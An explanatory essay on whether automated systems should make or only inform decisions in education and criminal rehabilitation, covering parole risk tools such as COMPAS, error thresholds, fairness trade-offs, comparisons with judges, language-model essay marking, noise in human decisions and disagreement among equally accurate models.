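# Should automated systems decide in education and criminal rehabilitation, or only inform the people who decide?

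## What separates a system that decides from one that only informs?

Schools, universities, courts and prisons make decisions that affect people for years. Exam boards mark scripts and award grades. Colleges place new students in ordinary or remedial courses, and universities choose which applicants to admit. Student offices identify undergraduates who seem likely to drop out and offer them help. Prisons choose who joins which training or treatment programme. Probation officers supervise convicted people in the community and, in many countries, write reports advising judges on sentences. Parole boards decide whether prisoners may serve the rest of their sentences outside prison, under supervision.

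An automated decision system may now play a part in any of this work. The term covers software that produces a score, a recommendation or an outcome for use in a decision about a person, from a fixed formula to a large language model. The scope of the term is hard to agree on. New York City set up an expert task force on such systems in 2018, and *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) reports that the task force spent its first months without agreeing how much to include. One open question was whether an Excel spreadsheet counted, and it should if its output affects who gets parole.

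Stevenson and Cox (2026) report in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that at least 27 US states use these tools to help with sentencing, and that officials also use them in parole, in placing prisoners and in setting levels of probation supervision. COMPAS, a well-known example, gives judges a score for the risk that a person will reoffend. Its designers have kept its variables private, according to *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a guide for public bodies by the British innovation foundation Nesta. Universities buy similar software, such as EAB's Navigate, which predicts things like whether a student will still be enrolled next autumn.

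People disagree about whether the system can settle the matter itself or should only inform politicians, public workers and citizens, who then make the judgment and answer for the result.

### From parole tables to language models

Statistical prediction in parole began in Illinois. In the 1920s Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied the records of paroled men and chose 21 factors, among them age, type of offence and work record. Each factor added one point or none to a man's score. Illinois adopted the method in 1933. Burgess (1936) ​explains in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that a prison "sociologist and actuary" told the parole board what share of men in a prisoner's group went on to violate parole, for example 1.5 per cent for inmate A, 30 per cent for B and 85 per cent for C. The members then had to "use their own best judgment",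 with a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history, the plans for a job and a home, and a hearing of the prisoner. Stevenson and Cox show that Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society and that his factors included race or nationality and a "social type" such as hobo or gangster. Almost none of the factors concerned behaviour in prison, so a man could do little there to improve his score. Stevenson and Cox do not think that these tainted origins condemn the tools now in use, but they ask whether the label "high risk" continues the old idea of the born criminal.

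Illinois was the only state with such an instrument until the 1960s, and parole boards elsewhere did not widely adopt the tables until the 1970s. By then the psychologist Paul Meehl had asked a more general question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He wanted to know whether an expert's informal judgement or a rule built on past frequencies predicts better when both have the same information and only a few outcomes are possible. Meehl favoured the rule, and closed with the line "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl limited this claim to multiple-choice questions with machine-readable data, and thought experts indispensable for open-ended questions. Far more data is machine-readable now. In 1986 Meehl could still remark that computers barely recognised printed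 characters, but language models now process detailed written records. Interview notes and officers' reports, which reached the board separately from the score in Burgess's Illinois, can now be used to calculate it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, drop out or fail, based on records of other people. It doesn't affect how the person is treated until somebody chooses a threshold, the score at which treatment changes. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes how software computes a score, then compares it with the threshold to put the person in one of two classes. The paper distinguishes this classification from the decision that a human usually makes after seeing the result.

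A threshold trades one kind of error for another. A false positive is a person whom the system flags and who would have done nothing wrong. A false negative is a person whom it passes and who then does. Burgess's 1928 table shows the trade well, because it covers 1,000 men who had already gone out on parole. Of these, 285 violated it, which makes the base rate (the share of the whole group in which the outcome occurs) 28.5 per cent. Suppose a board had applied his count of favourable factors mechanically to the same men:

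| Board refuses men with | Men refused | Of these, violators | Of these, men who kept parole | Violators released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 5 favourable factors | 25 | 19 | 6 | 266 |
| fewer than 10 favourable factors | 397 | 202 | 195 | 83 |

The stricter board prevents 183 more violations and keeps 189 more harmless men in prison. No one can tell from statistics which board is right, because that depends on how much liberty a state will take from some people to prevent offences by others. People have to choose that amount, even if they don't notice they are choosing.

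Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare tools without fixing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC means the tool ranks people in roughly the right order, but it does not determine where to set the threshold.

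### Degrees of delegation

An institution can hand over more or less of a decision. In rising order:

1. Statistics about groups. Burgess and his colleagues urged Illinois to publish yearly figures on how parole was working. Such figures inform voters and legislators and single out nobody.
2. A score on one person. The Illinois board learned that the man in front of it belonged to a group in which 30 per cent violate parole.
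3. A recommendation. Software advises that a new student should start in remedial mathematics, and a tutor agrees or disagrees.
4. A default that needs a reason to override. The student goes into the remedial class unless the tutor writes down why not.
5. A binding score that bars consideration. In Louisiana, a prisoner whose risk score is too high cannot come before the parole board at all.
6. A fully automatic outcome. A computer marks an essay and the mark goes on the certificate, with no human reader in between.

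A score is advisory when an official sees it and may depart from it. Such a departure is called an override. Discretion is the freedom to choose among the lawful outcomes in a case. The tutor still has discretion under a default, though using it takes some effort and perhaps some nerve. The Louisiana board has no discretion over a prisoner it never sees. Formally, then, a system decides when its score is binding and only informs when its score is advisory or sets a default.

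Whether a system decides or only informs doesn't depend on its technical sophistication. A legislature could make Burgess's sum of ones and zeros binding, while a language model may only summarise a file. A system can also decide some cases and leave others to people. In Norway, the immigration directorate's software grants some residence and citizenship applications by itself and leaves the rest to caseworkers (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). A university could similarly let software make offers but leave rejections to staff.

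In practice, a system that officially only informs can still shape the outcome. Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When campaigners went to court, the department replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But the risk level affected how closely an officer examined the application, and Palmiotto argues that a tool can violate rights in this way without making the final decision. Dropout-prediction software raises a similar problem. If advisers call only the students it flags, the others get no call, even though nobody decided against helping them.

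Officials may also let a system decide without being told to. They may accept its output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, or give an estimate too close to a number they have already seen, which is called anchoring. But more than a third of the frontline workers Nesta interviewed ignored their tool altogether. Very few simply deferred to it, apparently because their training had warned them so strongly against doing so, and several expected deference to grow once the novelty wore off. A score's official role is therefore weak evidence of how much it influences decisions.

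### Rules, measurements and predictions

The kind of task an institution delegates matters as much as how much it delegates, since an argument that is decisive against a reoffending score may not apply to a system that allocates school places. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguish software that applies written rules, software that imitates human judgements and software that derives its own rules by predicting an outcome. In schools and prisons, the corresponding tasks are applying a rule, measuring a performance and predicting conduct.

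In school admissions, families rank the schools they want, the authority publishes its priorities (a sibling already at the school, distance from home), and software works through the lists. A parent who dislikes the result is objecting to the rule, and can take that objection to the people who wrote it. Automation adds risk when programmers turn the rules into code, because they make mistakes or fill gaps in a vague policy and so end up making policy themselves. The software also can't take account of a fact that nobody foresaw. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite an American system for allotting home care in which an assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Rule-makers can also blame the software for their own decisions. When Stanford's medical centre put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff for Covid vaccines, its personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm",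 but Levy and colleagues note that the algorithm had done what the decision-makers' rules required.

Marking is different because the work already exists, so a second examiner can reread the script and judge whether the mark was right. Essay-marking software typically learns to reproduce the marks that teachers gave to similar work. It can reduce noise, the unwanted variation between decisions in like cases, such as two markers giving one essay different grades. The concern is that it may match teachers' marks without assessing the same qualities. A program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary will agree with teachers fairly often, since good writers tend to use it, but may miss an incoherent argument or factual errors. This objection concerns validity, and an exam board can test it by having people re-mark a sample.

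If a parole board refuses release because of a risk score, the prisoner gets no chance to prove the score wrong, and a false positive does not appear in the records. The software also usually predicts a proxy for the outcome that matters, such as arrest instead of crime, or college grades instead of everything a university hopes its students will do. Even an accurate prediction does not settle how to respond. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the decision that follows a prediction can be bad, and can itself change the outcome.

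Outsiders can easily confuse the three tasks. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams in England, the regulator's model calculated grades partly from schools' earlier results. The grades on the certificates were therefore predictions, though people read them as measurements.

### The positions

The argument for letting the system decide more often begins with officials' inconsistency. Two parole panels can disagree about the same file, and a pupil's grade can depend on who marked the paper. A fixed procedure treats like cases alike, and the people who write it have to state its purpose in advance. Meehl's reply to officials who protest that a case is different was "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". He argued for counting how often such hunches turn out right and ignoring them if they do worse than the actuarial table. On this view, an override needs evidence,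 and overrides that make results worse harm prisoners, pupils and victims of crime.

The opposite position is that a decision about a person takes judgement, which means weighing the facts and purposes that matter in the particular case, including ones that no rule foresaw. Recht adds that Meehl's contest measures only average success, while the person concerned cares about one case. The position also rests on accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. The Council of Europe takes this view of prisons and probation almost without qualification in its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024). It says that AI should assist staff, not replace them, and that decisions derived from a risk assessment "should not be automated" but should rest with designated professionals. Nesta similarly advises managers that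 staff should combine the tool's output with their own professional judgement, and challenge it.

A third view rejects the choice between deciding and informing, at least for predictions. Wang and colleagues examined eight systems, including COMPAS and Navigate, and found recurring flaws that better engineering does not easily fix. Social outcomes are hard to predict, the people scored differ from the people in the training data, and giving people a proper right to contest their scores uses up the savings that justified buying the tool. They conclude that basing decisions about individuals on machine-learned predictions of their futures is illegitimate by default, and that developers must show otherwise. Having an official make the final decision does not rebut this presumption, since the eight systems include COMPAS, which judges only consult. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness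 Is a Category Error?*, similarly argues that critics should look at the institution that uses a system before they look at the system's statistics. The presumption is most persuasive where a score leads someone to lose their liberty for something they have not done. It is harder to accept for Navigate, where a false alarm usually leads to a phone call from an adviser.

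## Do statistical predictions beat the judgement of professionals?

The case for letting a score decide is weak if the score predicts no better than the official it would replace. Researchers have been comparing statistical predictions with professional judgement since Meehl's book appeared in 1954. Formulas have usually done at least as well as people, but when they did better, the margin was often small. Some of the most impressive results come from models that researchers built for a study and no court uses.

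### Experts and formulas

Meehl's comparison gave the expert and the formula the same facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the expert's method clinical prediction and the formula's method mechanical prediction, and they count an interviewer's ratings among those facts. A probation officer's impression of a man can therefore be entered into the formula as a rating. The formula replaces only the officer's weighing of that impression against the other facts.

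*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared professionals' judgement with statistical formulas on questions of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Even where a formula has no substantial advantage in accuracy, an institution might prefer it because it costs little to run and always gives the same answer to the same facts. But an average across medicine and psychology does not show how much a parole board would gain from a particular tool.

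### How well the tools in use predict

Most of the tools used in criminal justice are simple. COMPAS calculates scores from 1 to 10 from the answers to 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs. Scores up to 4 count as low and scores from 8 as high, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk tools. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that most tools now in use rely on classical statistics rather than machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in past cases. It identifies only one machine-learning system in use, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole.

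The review collects AUCs from earlier surveys. An AUC of 0.73 means that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 73 times in 100. Six tools that courts use before trial scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Nine sentencing tools scored between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. A score of 0.57 is not much better than a coin toss. The makers of COMPAS, who have a commercial interest in such tools, say that researchers regard 0.70 to 0.75 as good.

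A parole board also needs to know whether the percentages are right. If a tool gives a group of prisoners a 10 per cent chance of reoffending, about 10 per cent of them should reoffend. This property is called calibration, and a tool can rank people well without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report a measure of calibration.

### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 Dressel and Farid tested whether COMPAS could beat people with no training. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 per cent. *Applying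 the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have used the result to argue that such tools are no more accurate than lay people. The argument matters in American courts because a judge may exclude expert evidence that amounts to common sense.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had been too easy for the human participants, who saw only five facts, all relevant, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. A judge reads a thick file and may never learn whether the defendant reoffended. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 645 people, varying the feedback, the amount of information and the share of defendants who reoffended.

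Under the original conditions, the researchers got nearly the same result as before, with participants right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. The difference was larger for predictions of arrest for violent crime, which followed in only 11 per cent of cases. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, participants with feedback 83 per cent, and participants without feedback 60 per cent. Participants kept overestimating the risk, although the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

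The 89 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because someone who predicted that nobody would commit a violent crime would have scored about the same. Ranking people by risk is a better test. In one set of cases, where 9 per cent of people went back to prison, some participants read fifteen facts about each person and got no feedback. The half of the people they rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who returned to prison, compared with 50 per cent for a random half. The figure was 74 per cent for the LSI-R, a questionnaire that courts and probation services use widely, and 80 per cent for the researchers' own statistical model. The extra facts improved the model's rankings but improved the participants' rankings little or not at all.

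These results weaken the claim that COMPAS predicts no better than strangers on the internet. They don't show that it predicts better than experienced probation officers, because neither experiment tested professionals.

### Judges and parole boards

Comparing a model with real judges is hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A model trained on people whom judges released may make wrong predictions about those they jailed, especially if the judges noticed something that the records don't include.

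*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets round this problem for bail decisions in New York. Cases there are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use the records of people released by lenient judges to estimate how defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they repeated the calculation under a range of assumptions. New York law also helps the comparison, because it tells judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or face another arrest, which is close to what the model predicted.

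The model did much better than the judges. It could have cut crime, which here mostly means failing to turn up in court, by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. It could have achieved such gains while reducing racial disparities. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky people who faced a minor charge and to treat safe people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it left out some of the noise in their decisions.

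Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with looser assumptions about what judges want to achieve. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Results were better when a model made only the decisions where such mistakes occur than when judges made them all. Whether results also improved when the model made every decision depended on how one weighs jailing people against preventing crime.

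In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) examined the New York State Parole Board, which granted parole in about 20 per cent of its hearings between 2012 and 2015. They trained a model on 4,168 men the board had released, using 91 facts about each, including age, sentence, time in prison and arrest history. The model predicted arrest within three years with an AUC of 0.79, and arrest for a violent felony with an AUC of 0.72. Predicted risk was about the same for the men the board had refused as for those it had released. They estimated that if the board had released the lowest-risk men first, it could have released 80 per cent of the men who came before it without raising the arrest rate.

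This depends on the model being right about men whom the board kept in prison. To test that, Laqueur and Copus followed 6,784 men whom the board had refused and who left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted that 9 per cent would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7 per cent were. They also looked at 2017, when the board's release rate rose to 31 per cent, perhaps because of bad press and new members. The model predicted that 15 per cent of the men released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 per cent were. So the model somewhat underestimates the risk of men whom the board tends to refuse. Even if those men were twice as risky as predicted, the board could have released 49 per cent.

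The arrest rate here is the share of released men who are arrested. A board that released four times as many men, with the same arrest rate, would see about four times as many arrests over the next three years, although many of the men released would have left prison before long anyway. A governor who read only "no increase in the arrest rate" might not expect the number of arrests to rise.

Laqueur and Copus also cannot say whether the board judged risk badly or had other aims. Only about 1 per cent of men released after serving time for second-degree murder were later arrested for violence, compared with almost 12 per cent of those who had served time for third-degree burglary. A board that is reluctant to release murderers despite this difference may be punishing them further or avoiding bad publicity, and the law allows it to consider more than risk. The board had also adopted COMPAS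 after a change in the law in 2011, so it wasn't relying on unaided judgement. The researchers take no position on whether boards should use a model like theirs to decide.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the tools. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor checklist that American courts use before trial. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the checklist's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, and following them would have meant cash bail for more people who did not reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that if Virginia's judges had always followed the state's sentencing tool, they would have sent fewer people to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the overall evidence mixed. The two New York studies used machine-learning models that drew on large sets of local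 records, while courts mostly use something closer to the checklist, so a government that buys an ordinary risk tool should not expect the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues calculated.

All this research also counts arrests, convictions or missed court dates, because no complete record of offences exists. Many crimes go unreported, and an area with more police will have more arrests for the same behaviour. A tool can therefore predict arrests more accurately than it predicts offending. The problem is worst for offences like drug possession, where the police have a lot of choice about whom to search. Laqueur and Copus concentrated on violent felonies partly because victim surveys suggest that arrests for violence follow offending more closely.

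### One tool, two thresholds

Suppose a tool with an AUC of about 0.73 scores 1,000 prisoners, of whom 400 will reoffend if released. The parole board denies parole to everyone the tool flags, and can choose a lower or higher threshold for flagging.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, would reoffend | 280 | 140 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 220 | 60 |
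| Reoffenders missed | 120 | 260 |
| Correct predictions | 660 | 680 |

The AUC is the same in both columns because it measures only the order in which the tool ranks people. The other statistics differ. Of the people flagged under the stricter threshold, 70 per cent would reoffend, compared with 56 per cent of those flagged under the lower one. But the lower threshold catches 70 per cent of all reoffenders, and the stricter one only 35 per cent. Overall accuracy is slightly higher under the stricter threshold, at 68 per cent against 66, but this measure counts keeping a harmless man in prison and releasing a man who reoffends as equally bad errors, and a board need not weigh them equally.

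Suppose that missing one reoffender is *w* times as bad as one needless refusal. The errors under the lower threshold are as bad as 220 + 120*w* needless refusals, and those under the stricter one are as bad as 60 + 260*w*. The two totals are equal when *w* is 160/140, or about 1.14. A board should therefore choose the stricter threshold if it thinks the two errors are equally bad, but the lower one if it thinks missing a reoffender is twice as bad.

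*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of *w* from 2.6 to more than 15. All of these favour the lower threshold, but at 15, releasing nobody would be better still. It would mean 600 needless refusals, while the lower threshold would do harm equivalent to 2,020. Few people would accept a system that never grants parole, so few really believe *w* is 15 for ordinary offences. To set *w*, somebody has to compare a stranger's year in prison with a burglary or an assault, and the answer will differ between a shoplifter and a rapist.

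### The dispute over COMPAS and race

Errors may also affect one group more than another. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of who faced new charges within two years. Police arrested 61 per cent of those rated likely to reoffend, but only 20 per cent of those predicted to commit violent crimes did so. COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants roughly equally often, but in different ways. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk, while white defendants were more often labelled low-risk and then reoffended.

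Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied by showing that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues showed that COMPAS was also calibrated, since a given score went with about the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Both sides' calculations were correct, but they used different tests.

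Chouldechova proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across those groups. In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, as measured by arrests. A hypothetical tool assesses 1,000 people from each group. In both groups, it flags two-thirds of the reoffenders, and two-thirds of the people it flags reoffend.

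- Of the 1,000 black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool catches 340. These are two-thirds of the people it flags, so it also flags 170 who do not reoffend. They make up 35 per cent of the 490 harmless black defendants.
- Of the 1,000 white defendants, 390 reoffend and the tool catches 260. It also flags 130 who do not reoffend, or 21 per cent of the 610 harmless white defendants.

The general formula is

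FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the share of harmless people flagged, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders missed. If PPV is the same in two groups and p differs, then FPR or FNR must differ as well. A court could equalise the false positives by giving black defendants a higher threshold, but a high-risk label would then mean a greater chance of reoffending for a black defendant than for a white one.

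The formula holds for any way of sorting people into two classes, including a parole board's own judgement. Going back to human judgement would not remove the conflict, and would make it harder to measure. The proof also does not show that COMPAS is unbiased. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing, and a tool can reproduce that part of the gap and still pass Northpointe's test.

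The choice between the measures depends partly on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova analyses cases where it brings a harsher penalty, so a false positive means prison time for a harmless person. The PCRA, a score for American federal probation officers, is instead meant to guide efforts to reduce a person's risk. A false positive there may give someone help he didn't need, and missing someone who needed help may be the worse mistake.

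### Marking by language models

Marks are easier to check than predictions. How well software awards them depends heavily on the kind of question.

Software does well at marking short questions with definite answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 at Durham University. One test used 1,151 physics questions from textbooks and from GCSE and A-level papers, the exams that English pupils take at about 16 and 18. Given the correct solutions, the models ranked the answers much as human markers did, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) reports similarly close agreement between GPT-5 and a human marker on curriculum questions.

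There are two reasons for caution. The answers in the Durham test came from older chatbots rather than pupils, whose mistakes may be harder to judge. And when the researchers supplied a deliberately wrong solution, the models relied on it more than on the physics, and their errors grew sharply, becoming nearly four times as large for Claude. An error in an exam board's answer key could therefore distort the marking of every script, whereas a human marker might notice it.

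Essays are much harder to mark automatically. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities had already marked for students' degrees. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them. They first tried 27 sets of instructions, some with the full marking criteria and some with the usual spread of grades, on a fifth of the assignments, then used each model's best set on the rest.

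At Cambridge, the best model's ranking of the essays had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, within the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that earlier studies of comparable work had found between two human markers. At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the models came near the bottom of that range or below it. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that the software gave the right degree class to 63 per cent of the essays at Cambridge, 53 per cent at Nottingham and 35 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect that the range of grades explains the difference, and say that it was narrowest at Cambridge. This fits their own data poorly, since the marks were most tightly bunched at Nottingham. The type of work may matter more, since all the Cambridge essays came from supervised exams and all the Manchester ones from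 coursework.

All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. Essays that examiners had marked at 75, a solid first, got several points less from the models on average, and essays marked at 50 got several more. Averaging the models' marks didn't reliably help, because they all had this bias. Each model gave the same or a similar mark when it marked an essay again, so a university that switched to one would reduce the variation between markers but would mark all its best students down. The models also gave more weight than the examiners did to features of language such as length, range of vocabulary and complex sentences, which is a long-standing criticism of essay-marking software.

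Marks bunched toward the middle in biology too. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a test of two versions of ChatGPT on 50 bioscience essays, in which the software marked weak essays higher than humans did and strong ones lower. In one case, the software's mark and the human marker's differed by 40 out of 100.

These studies all treat the human mark as correct, which is doubtful for essays. At Durham, five experienced markers read the same 55 scripts, each made up of five short physics essays. The average correlation between two markers was 0.054, so they hardly agreed on which scripts were better. The models at first marked about 14 points lower than the humans on average. After the researchers showed them sample scripts with marks, the models came within 3 to 6 points of the average human mark for a script, while two human markers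 typically differed by nearly 7. But the models' ranking of the scripts still had almost no relation to the humans' ranking. The models had learned what marks usually look like, so they could get close to the average without telling good essays from bad ones.

Yeadon and colleagues illustrate the problem with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives those same marks in reverse order gets the average and the spread right but ranks the worst essay first. Exam boards should be wary of a supplier who reports only that its software's marks are close to human marks on average. They should ask whether the software puts scripts in the right order, and check this using scripts on which several examiners agree. Stronger models released since these tests may mark essays better, but the Durham scripts could not be used to test this, because the examiners did not agree on which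 ones were good.

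## What are the arguments for letting the system decide?

Formulas often predict only a little better than professionals, so people who want systems to make the decisions do not rely on accuracy alone. They also argue that a system treats similar cases the same way, keeps out favouritism and prejudice, and lets an institution decide more cases, and that officials who override it usually make results worse. These arguments are much stronger for some tasks than for others.

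### Like cases and noisy people

Suppose two burglars with the same record commit the same crime, and one gets probation while the other gets a year in prison because a different judge heard his case. The second man has a complaint even if a year is a reasonable sentence for burglary. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms prevent this unequal treatment because they eliminate noise. In *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), an interview with The Regulatory Review, he traces noise to three sources. Some judges are stricter overall than others. Judges also differ in what they are strict about, so one may be strict about claims of depression and another about claims of chronic pain. And the same judge may be harsher when tired.

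Researchers have measured noise in sentencing several times. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. On average, the sentences chosen by two random judges differed by more than 3.5 years. All the judges agreed on a prison sentence in only three of the cases, according to the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast. But the judges read short descriptions and their answers had no consequences, so some of the variation may have come from inattention.

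*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) compares the sentences that 232 Polish judicial candidates gave the same offender in an exam taken early in their careers. The candidates had six and a half hours to pass sentence from the same court file of more than 100 pages, and their job prospects depended on how well they did. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. With that split, two candidates picked at random would choose different kinds of punishment about 61 per cent of the time. Experienced judges might agree more often.

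Real decisions also vary with who makes them. Nguyen and Ridgeway, in *Judges on the Benchmark*, compared judges with colleagues who had handled statistically similar cases, and found that the harshest were 22 percentage points more likely to lock people up. *Vacancies and Zombie Commissioners Leave Opening for Parole Reform in New York*, an article in the magazine Bolts, reports an analysis of nearly 20,000 parole hearings between 2018 and 2020. Panels that included Carol Shapiro, a commissioner with a background in social work, granted release in more than 61 per cent of their hearings. According to Bolts, no other commissioner's panels granted release in much more than half of theirs.

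In England, exam boards check their markers by slipping in answers that senior examiners have already marked. In *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for the exam regulator Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marks from 2017, nearly all from such checks, to estimate the chance that a candidate gets the grade the senior examiners' marks would produce. The chance was 96 per cent for one mathematics qualification but only 52 per cent for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, more than 95 per cent of candidates would get that grade or one next to it.

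Not all of this variation is error. Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, and that the percentages would be somewhat higher if exam boards recorded all the legitimate marks. A supporter of automation can reply that a candidate who misses a university place by one grade is still unlucky if another legitimate mark would have got her in.

Consistency can also make errors worse. Software that marks the best essays down, as the language models in the university tests did, does so on every paper a good student sits. A strict human marker may affect only one paper, and a lenient one may make up for it on the next. Ofqual's figures fit this, since results for whole qualifications were generally more consistent than results for individual papers. A defendant usually gets one judge and one sentence, so one judge's severity or leniency isn't offset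 by another's. The noise argument is therefore stronger for courts than for exams.

An institution can also reduce noise without automating anything, as when an exam board has two people mark each essay. Noise is a reason to have rules, but people can apply rules without software. American judges once had little to constrain them except very wide statutory limits, as Grunwald notes in *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*. Since 1987, federal guidelines have given them a range for each combination of offence and criminal record. Differences between judges shrank, although a judge still passed every sentence.

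### Equally accurate models can disagree

A formula treats like cases alike, but somebody has to choose the formula. If an equally accurate formula would have rated a prisoner differently, his rating depends on an arbitrary choice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measures how often this happens in data from Catalonia, where prisons have had a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff use its ratings in reports that judges consider when they decide on parole.

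The researchers collected records of about 17,500 releases, with 43 facts about each prisoner, and identified who had gone back to prison for a new crime committed within five years. They built 78 scoring formulas with almost the same accuracy. The formulas gave quite different weights to the same facts. All had similar error rates across groups, and none could raise a prisoner's score because he had made progress in rehabilitation. The researchers compared the formulas' predictions for 1,881 people who left prison in 2019.

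Equally accurate formulas can still disagree often about the same prisoner. Suppose each formula is wrong about 35 per cent of prisoners, roughly the error rate of the researchers' basic models. If all the formulas are wrong about the same prisoners, they never disagree. If the errors are spread as evenly as possible, 35 per cent of the formulas are wrong about any given prisoner, and two formulas picked at random disagree about him with probability 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46 per cent.

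In practice, two formulas picked at random disagreed about only 9 per cent of the prisoners, because they mostly made the same mistakes. All 78 formulas agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the prisoners. The rest were mostly people near the threshold, and two formulas picked at random disagreed about 30 per cent of them. Earlier studies, including some that used COMPAS data, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that this is partly because their own formulas had to meet other requirements besides accuracy.

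So the choice of formula causes less variation here than the choice of judge seems to, though it's easier to agree on two categories than on four kinds of sentence. But the variation between formulas is harder to notice. A prison service that installed one of the 78 formulas would see perfectly consistent ratings, even though for nearly a third of prisoners at least one equally good formula would have given the opposite rating. Such a prisoner could complain that the service had no good reason to prefer the formula that counted against him, though not that it had treated a similar man better.

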